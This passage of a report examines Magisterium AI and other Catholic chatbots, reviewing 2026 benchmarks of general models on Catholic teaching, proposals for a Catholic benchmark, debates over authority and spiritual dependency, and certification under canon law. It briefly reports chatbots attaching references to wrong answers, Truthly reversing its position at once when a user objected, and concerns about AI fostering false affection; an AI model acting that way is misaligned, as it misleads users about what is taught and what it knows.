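Ang found other weaknesses outside the comparison. When he asked why the Holy Spirit came only after Jesus's Ascension, Magisterium AI wrote seven conventional paragraphs supported by Church documents. He found a better explanation through Google on the Catholic Answers website, which took two paragraphs and cited the key biblical passage. He could limit the system to a single document by naming it in his question, but he could not get it to leave out *Fiducia Supplicans*, even in its slower reasoning mode.

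### Ranking the sources

Ang proposes ranking documents by their recency, their authority and the idiom of their period, which would help with the question of women deacons. Recency alone would not have prevented the mistake, because the journal articles were recent, but ranking by authority would have put the synod's document above them. However, Ang leaves it to the developers to combine the criteria and gives no rule for when they conflict. The system also can only rank texts it has. An academic quoted in his study worried that the chatbot would favour modern documents because many older Latin works were still missing from its database.

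### What general chatbots do with Catholic teaching

In *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era* (2026), Bierzyński, a Polish priest and media scholar, tested 15 general models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not Magisterium AI. He asked each model to rate 20 statements about marriage from a decree of the Polish bishops on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). He tested each model once, in Polish, on 7 July 2025.

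The models' average agreement rating was 2.17, and two-thirds of the ratings were 1 or 2. The statement that excluding monogamy or fidelity makes a marriage invalid had the highest average, 3.33. The lowest average was 1.40, for both the statement that Catholic divorce is always impossible and the statement that a civil marriage alone is not a true marriage for Catholics.

These figures measure the models' agreement with Catholic teaching, not their knowledge of it. The prompt told each model to answer as "an intelligent being with your own beliefs" and to use its personal and contemporary moral perspective. A scholar who rejects Catholic teaching on divorce could give that statement a 1 and still explain the teaching accurately. The highest average, 3.25, came from Wenxin, a Chinese model that gave mostly neutral ratings. Bierzyński concludes that the Holy See urgently needs its own AI system,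 but his test can't show whether general chatbots misrepresent Catholic teaching when asked to explain it.

The AllFaith benchmark, which a consortium of four American universities launched in May 2026, tests general models for two other habits. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied whether models mention religion when answering everyday questions, such as how to forgive someone or save a marriage. They surveyed 1,125 Americans about whether they would expect answers to 343 such questions to mention religion, then chose the 150 questions with the widest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers. On those questions, 27 models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers.

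This selection makes the gap look larger than it would be across all 343 questions. People's expectations were also moderate, averaging close to "maybe". The grading may have been stricter than intended. Wingate and colleagues planned to count any mention of a religious leader, but they present one answer as containing no religion even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". Still, the results support Sanders' complaint that general chatbots tend to answer personal questions in secular terms.

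*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond to someone thinking of changing religion. In each prompt, a user who had always belonged to one group felt drawn to another. The 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, allowed 182 possible moves, and the models produced 3,640 responses. GPT 5.4, one of the 20 models, rated each response from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each group, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining.

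Catholicism was among the highest-scoring groups. Models generally encouraged people to join it and were neutral about leaving it. Baylor University's announcement of the findings called this pattern a bias, but Israelsen and colleagues decline to, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they demand of them. Models can show this tilt and still leave religion out of their answers to the everyday questions, because those questions didn't mention religion and these prompts did. The tilt is also weak evidence of how accurate their answers are.

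### How much a page of instructions helps

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the personal advice that many people want from Magisterium AI. It measures whether general models give advice consistent with the user's own religion. Its Catholic section has 76 dilemmas based mainly on the Catechism. Advice that a wise Catholic companion would endorse scores +1, and advice that goes against Catholic teaching scores −1. The user pushes back after the first answer, and the main score covers the whole conversation.

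The researchers gave the model each dilemma in three ways: with no information about the user's faith, with one line identifying the user as a practising Catholic, or with a one-page guide to Catholic counsel.

| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.33 | +0.73 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.30 | +0.65 | +0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.76 |
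| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.16 | +0.28 | +0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.68 | −0.36 | +0.20 |
| Average | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |

In one dilemma, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a dying father, and both siblings favour assisted dying. Told that the user was Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra explained why the Church rejects assisted dying, described alternatives and suggested calling a priest. One of the judges gave this answer +1. The user then asked the model to set faith aside, and it replied that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry great weight. The score fell to −1, although the model had not misstated Catholic teaching and had given the secular view the user requested. The benchmark therefore requires a model to keep giving Catholic advice under pressure, as well as to be faithful in Sanders' sense.

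The scores have other limits. Two AI models did the judging, and one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also being tested. The Catholic reviewer, Walter Scheirer of Notre Dame, co-wrote the paper, and the review covered the guide and a sample of ten dilemmas.

Even so, the results weaken the case for training a Catholic model from scratch, since a page of instructions brought two general models close to the maximum score. Magisterium AI also gives instructions, along with Church documents, to a model built by others, so it might do as well, but Kadous and colleagues did not test it. The choice of underlying model also matters, since Qwen3-235B scored lower with the guide than Claude Sonnet 5 did without knowing the user's religion.

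A companion experiment partly supports Sanders. The guide lost some of its effect when other text separated it from the user's question, as could happen in a long conversation. The researchers therefore trained an existing open model, Google's Gemma, to give such advice without a guide. It improved even on dilemmas left out of its training, and when the intervening text grew, its performance declined about half as fast as the guide's. This suggests that building values into a model has advantages over instructions alone. But the researchers built them in by fine-tuning, which Sanders says failed for Longbeard.

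### What a Catholic benchmark would have to measure

Sanders has proposed that the Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on AI, which brings together several Vatican departments, help build a Catholic benchmark. An independent test would be useful because the maker of a rival product runs the existing Catholic Faith Index, and Longbeard reported Ephrem's success on a benchmark it wrote itself.

Benchmarks meant for all Christians leave out much of what a Catholic test would need. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) presents one that omits sacramental theology and church governance because Christians disagree about them, so it would not include a question about who can be ordained.

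*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) is a more useful starting point. Its benchmark of 120 scenarios uses three levels: core doctrines, serious disagreements between churches, and matters on which Christians are free to differ. It penalises a model for overstating certainty on matters in the third level, or for treating defined Catholic dogma as private opinion. But Chao designed the levels for Protestants. His Catholic equivalents are dogma, other definitive teaching and theological opinion, with no separate level for authoritative teaching that the Church could still revise, even though most Church documents contain such teaching.

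A Catholic benchmark would therefore need to grade the content of an answer separately from the degree of certainty it claims. The question of women deacons shows why:

| Answer | Current rule | Degree of certainty | Use of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman can become a deacon (2023) | Wrong | Not addressed | Missed canon 1024 |
| The Church definitively teaches that she cannot (Zagano's test) | Right | Overstated | Presented journal articles as settled teaching |
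| She cannot under present law, but the Church has not ruled definitively | Right | Right | Canon 1024 and the 2025 commission |

If graders accepted a simple "no," the last two answers would get the same mark. Graders would also have to check that the references support each claim, since Magisterium AI has attached references to wrong answers. The answer key would need dates and regular updates, because a new Vatican document can change the correct answer.

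Some questions should have no settled answer, to test whether a system reports this or invents a Church position. Others should come in several wordings, including some that avoid the relevant document's terms, and some should have the user argue back. Personal dilemmas would need separate scores for stating the teaching correctly and giving sound advice, because a model can do one without the other.

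To show whether Magisterium AI adds anything, the commission would have to put the same questions to general chatbots, first on their own and then with a short Catholic guide and access to the same documents. Catholic experts should grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Longbeard could share what it has learned about users' questions, but it should not see the final questions in advance or control which results the commission publishes.

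## Authority, spiritual risk and the Catholic response

Even a correct answer from Magisterium AI has no authority of its own. A canon that the chatbot quotes accurately binds Catholics only because the Church enacted it. A parish priest isn't part of the magisterium either, but he teaches under a bishop who can correct him or stop him from preaching, while only the company that runs the chatbot oversees it.

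### Longbeard's links to the Church

Longbeard has links to Church institutions, but they don't amount to approval of Magisterium AI's answers. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches at two pontifical institutions in Rome, sits on Longbeard's scholarly advisory board, but his role doesn't commit those institutions to the product. The company's partnership with the Pontifical Gregorian University and the Pontifical Oriental Institute covers scanning books for the library, not what a model writes from them. Longbeard also works with bishops' conferences, but a conference can do this without judging the product's doctrine. The prayer app Hallow, whose chat feature runs on Magisterium AI, is a private business.

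According to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, the Vatican has not formally approved the chatbot. Sanders did not claim approval from any other Church body in his reply to Abadal or in his London lecture.

Sanders does emphasise papal encouragement. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV sent a message to the Builders AI Forum, a gathering of Catholic technologists that Sanders founded. Leo wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. In London a month later, Sanders (2025) called the message "our marching order" and said that Catholics must build tools like Magisterium AI and Ephrem. Marc Barnes, who wrote New Polity's essay against the chatbot, replied that Leo had asked developers to cultivate moral discernment and serve evangelisation, but had not said that a chatbot does either. Barnes is right that the call to build these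 tools is Sanders' own conclusion. Sanders was also a guest at the Vatican launch of Leo's encyclical on AI, but Anthropic's Olah was too, so an invitation doesn't imply approval of a guest's product.

Longbeard also sponsors the news site Crux, where Shiner interviewed Sanders at length in November 2026. In December Crux ran a piece by Shiner and asked in the headline whether Catholic AI is "a deal with the devil".

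### The case for easier access

Supporters argue that the Church's tradition is of little use to people who can't navigate it. In *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, a June 2026 interview on the radio show On Point, Baggot described a newcomer who opens the Vatican website, sees a long list of Latin titles and doesn't know where to start. He called Magisterium AI a "digital librarian" that lists the relevant documents, points to particular paragraphs and adds a short summary. He told listeners to read the original documents too.

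In an example from Catholic Stand, the writer asked how to learn contemplative prayer. The answer compared a beginner's efforts to drawing water from a well, an image made famous by the sixteenth-century mystic Teresa of Ávila, and each footnote linked to an original source. Someone who had never heard of Teresa could therefore get from an ordinary question to the classic books on prayer, which would be harder with a library catalogue.

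### Does the chatbot borrow the Church's authority?

Abadal's essay, published by Public Discourse, describes how a tool for finding documents could become an authority in practice. People tend to trust automated answers over their own judgement (automation bias). They are also most likely to reach for a phone under stress, when arranging to see a priest takes time. The tool's references also make its answers look official. Abadal thinks this "risks transferring authority from the Church to a machine", and that names like "Magisterium AI" add to the confusion. She would object even to a more accurate tool, because the Holy Spirit does not guide a language model's output.

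Sanders replies that the chatbot is an instrument for finding sources. In a post summarised by Catholic Stand, he wrote that a scholar doesn't seek communion with a card catalogue, and that a law library is not a judge. He said that the AI has no teaching authority and that its name describes what is in the library.

The comparison to a card catalogue fits the search and the links, but it fits the answer less well because a card catalogue doesn't write answers. A law library that also drafted an opinion on each visitor's case would be a closer comparison. If the name refers to the collection, "Magisterium Library" would have been clearer.

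Sanders also promotes the chatbot as much more than a catalogue. In his letter replying to Abadal, he called for "tireless, 24/7 digital missionaries" and wrote that the chatbot's fidelity to Church teaching far exceeds that of the average layperson and even many clergy. He cited no test to support that comparison. Users who believe him have good reason to defer to the chatbot over their local priest, which is what Abadal fears.

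Barnes sees a deeper problem than the name, because nobody vouches for an answer that a chatbot composes. He argues in New Polity that teaching the faith is a form of witness, in which a believer hands on what other believers have seen and heard. He adds that a language model produces even its correct answers by probability, just as a die that always lands on six is still a die.

The point about probability would also count against human teachers, who make mistakes too, as Sanders told Abadal. The point about witness is harder to answer. A priest who explains the Trinity badly can be asked what he meant, and he can take it back because he believes something better. But this point applies to the sentences the model composes, not to a passage by Augustine that a reader reaches through a link, since Augustine is the witness there.

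Prassas (2026) raises a further risk of paraphrase in *Beware the Benedict Bot*, which concerns Benedict AI. The Benedict XVI Society announced this model in May 2026 and trained it on the late pope's writings. Prassas points out that the integrity of doctrine depends on precise wording. In the fourth century, for example, bishops fought over whether the Son is of the same substance as the Father or of similar substance, and the two Greek words differ by one letter. Magisterium AI also restates doctrine in new words each time, but it could reduce the risk by quoting the defining sentence wherever one exists.

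### Priests, community and the work of understanding

Abadal also worries that when answers come easily, people lose the chance to develop prudence, the virtue of applying general principles to a particular situation. She cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that memory and experience perfect prudence, and compares it to shooting a basketball, which nobody learns by watching someone else. If a chatbot simply told the woman who asked about her brother's registry-office wedding to attend, she would miss the deliberation that might prepare her for the next hard choice.

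A friend or confessor who simply told her what to do would cause the same loss. Abadal accepts this, since she writes that people can't learn prudence if they only get answers from others. Her argument therefore counts more against habitual use than against looking up what the Church teaches and then thinking it over.

Sanders responds that Magisterium AI is an "off-ramp" that answers a question and then directs the user to a parish, the sacraments or a spiritual director, whereas general chatbots are designed to keep people talking. Baggot told On Point that the system is not meant to hear confessions, and that it should help people find a real community, which will be messy and sometimes disappointing. He added that priests need these encounters too, because hearing a good confession moves him to grow.

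Catholic teaching holds that only a priest can absolve sins, so a chatbot clearly cannot take over confession. Advice is harder to separate from a priest's work. According to Catholic Stand, a growing number of users are lay Catholics, particularly young Western men, who ask about pornography, anger and guilt. Sanders wants the chatbot to sound like a librarian, but he recognises that it may replace human relationships if it is too warm, and that it fails people who came for help if it is too detached.

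Barnes' trial suggests that Magisterium AI has not always kept to the librarian's tone. The chatbot greeted him with "Good morning! What can I help you accomplish today?" When he asked what God wanted from his life, it wished him peace and recommended a prayer. Barnes objected that nobody had wished him anything. Longbeard could remove such phrases without making the answers less useful. Peter Cooney, who founded the rival Acutis AI with his brother Thomas, told Catholic Standard that the brothers designed their product to remind users that they are talking to a machine. That would not satisfy Barnes, who thinks conversing with a machine is irrational even for someone who knows what it is.

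Usage figures don't show whether the off-ramp works. The low average number of prompts per user could mean that people got an answer and went to see a priest, or that they lost interest. To find out, Longbeard would have to ask users what they did next. In September 2026, Barone reported a wider concern, with experts warning of emotional dependency among people who turn to AI for spiritual guidance.

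Sanders shares the concern, and told Shiner that false affection from AI models is one of the three main problems the technology poses for the Church. In August 2026 he wrote that real friendship can begin to feel like too much effort when a system is always available and agreeable.

His plans for Ephrem, the personal spiritual guide, are hard to reconcile with that warning. In London he compared it to JARVIS, the assistant in the *Iron Man* films, which knows its owner's schedule, health, projects and values. Unlike a librarian, whom a reader consults and then leaves, a household assistant is useful because it is always there and knows the family well. Running Ephrem at home would keep the family's data away from other companies, but it would not prevent attachment. People may even confide more in a system they know to be private.

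### What the Vatican has said

Two Vatican documents on AI in general are relevant to these worries, though neither assesses Magisterium AI. The first, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), is a note on artificial and human intelligence from the departments for doctrine and for culture and education. *Antiqua et nova* states that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". It describes human intelligence as something people exercise in relationships: "We learn with others, and we learn through others." It adds that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or establish authentic relationships.

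This supports Abadal's view that a chatbot should not make moral decisions for people, but it doesn't rule out using one to find a document. In a later passage, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the departments observe that some people are tempted to seek meaning or fulfilment in AI, when only communion with God can satisfy that longing. A chatbot that sends people to prayer and the sacraments would be consistent with this warning, but not one that became their main spiritual companion.

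The second document is *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo's May 2026 encyclical. As an encyclical, it carries more weight than a note from Vatican departments. In passages quoted by Sanders, Leo warns that people "may gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections" and recommends "digital sobriety". He also warns that AI can simulate understanding without understanding what it produces. Baggot stresses a more hopeful passage, in which Leo tells developers that good and wise design can share in the Creator's work. Both men work with Magisterium AI, and they quote the warnings as well as the encouragement.

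Leo has been more specific about preaching. ArnoldIT's *The Vatican and AI* (2026) quotes a report that he told priests of the Diocese of Rome to resist the "temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". Two months earlier, Sanders had told his London audience that Magisterium AI could give them the answer they needed for a homily. Both positions may be compatible with a priest using the chatbot to find a passage and then writing the sermon himself. The report is a brief account of a closed meeting and doesn't show whether Leo would accept that.

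### Disagreement that a summary can hide

A chatbot can also represent official texts accurately and still mislead people about the subject. The Irish Catholic writer Ó Conaill, in *Magisterium AI and the Inadequacy of Official Church Teaching on the Atonement*, calls the system a "digestive" processor of Church documents and expects it to be a useful, though not infallible, point of reference. His title points to a problem that better software can't fix, because a faithful summary will be inadequate if the teaching itself is.

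Even if the chatbot's job is to represent Church teaching rather than correct it, as Sanders could fairly reply, that job includes showing what the Church has left undefined. The atonement is the doctrine that Christ's death reconciles people with God, and the Church has never defined a single theory of how it does so. An answer based only on the medieval theologian Anselm's theory, that Christ made satisfaction for the honour sin had denied to God, could cite excellent sources and still leave readers unaware of the other explanations.

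The philosopher Michael Pakaluk tried questions of this kind on Magisterium AI, Truthly, Acutis AI and Anthropic's Claude, which anyone can instruct to answer from a sound Catholic point of view (Pakaluk, in *Oh, Sorry for More AI!*). One question was whether there are more angels than human beings. Pakaluk wanted to hear that the matter is open and that Aquinas thought there were far more angels, and only Claude's answer met that standard. Claude also did best on whether to love a holy cousin more than a corrupt brother. Sanders defends Magisterium AI by comparing it to a catalogue, but Pakaluk complained that it paraphrased dozens of texts like an index, without weighing them.

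Truthly made the opposite mistake when Pakaluk asked about the bombing of Hiroshima. By his account, it answered that most Catholics considered the bombing justified and a "strong minority" did not. The Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities, so a count of Catholic opinion was a poor guide to Church teaching. When Pakaluk objected, Truthly immediately agreed that the bombing was unjustified. His test can't show which product is better, because he was one user asking four questions and he recalled Truthly's answer from memory. It does show that a chatbot can present Church teaching as a matter of opinion, and can also hide a real difference of opinion.

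Baggot's advice to read the originals helps only partly. Checking a reference can expose a misquotation, but not a document that the search missed or a theologian whom the answer left out. The mistaken answer about women deacons in 2023 was an error of this kind. For disputed subjects, the chatbot could first state what the Church has settled, then give the main permitted positions with a source for each, so that readers could check every side.

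### Who could certify a Catholic chatbot?

Several private products now claim to be faithful to Church teaching. Acutis AI, which had about 5,000 users in July 2026, answers questions of faith and morals from a library of Catholic texts and passes everything else to a commercial model the user chooses. Truthly markets itself as a Catholic AI companion, and Benedict AI promises fidelity through its use of canon law. Parents and teachers have no official mark to help them compare these products.

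Canon law already gives bishops some relevant powers. Canon 216 forbids any undertaking to claim the name "Catholic" without the consent of the competent Church authority, though bishops would have to decide whether a slogan such as "Catholic AI" makes that claim. Canon 827 requires a bishop's approval before anyone publishes a catechism or other writing for religious instruction. Under canon 829, however, approval of a work covers the original text but not new editions or translations.

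That last rule makes a chatbot difficult to approve, because it writes a new text for every question and its owner can replace the underlying model overnight. A bishop could approve a fixed library or a set of tested answers, but he could not read every answer in advance. A workable certificate would have to name the version tested, carry a date and lapse when the company made a major change.

It is also unclear who should issue one. A single bishop has authority over his own diocese, but people use Magisterium AI all over the world. A bishops' conference could test answers in its own languages. Sanders wants the Vatican's commission on AI to help build a benchmark, but the commission exists to coordinate departments and draft policy, so certifying products would be a new task. Pontifical universities have the expertise, but those that work with Longbeard would have a conflict of interest.

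An official seal could also worsen the problem Abadal describes, since users would have more reason to treat each answer as the Church's own. A narrower certificate would avoid some of that risk. It could confirm that the library's documents are genuine and complete and that the links lead to the right passages, while stating plainly that no Church authority has approved the model's answers.
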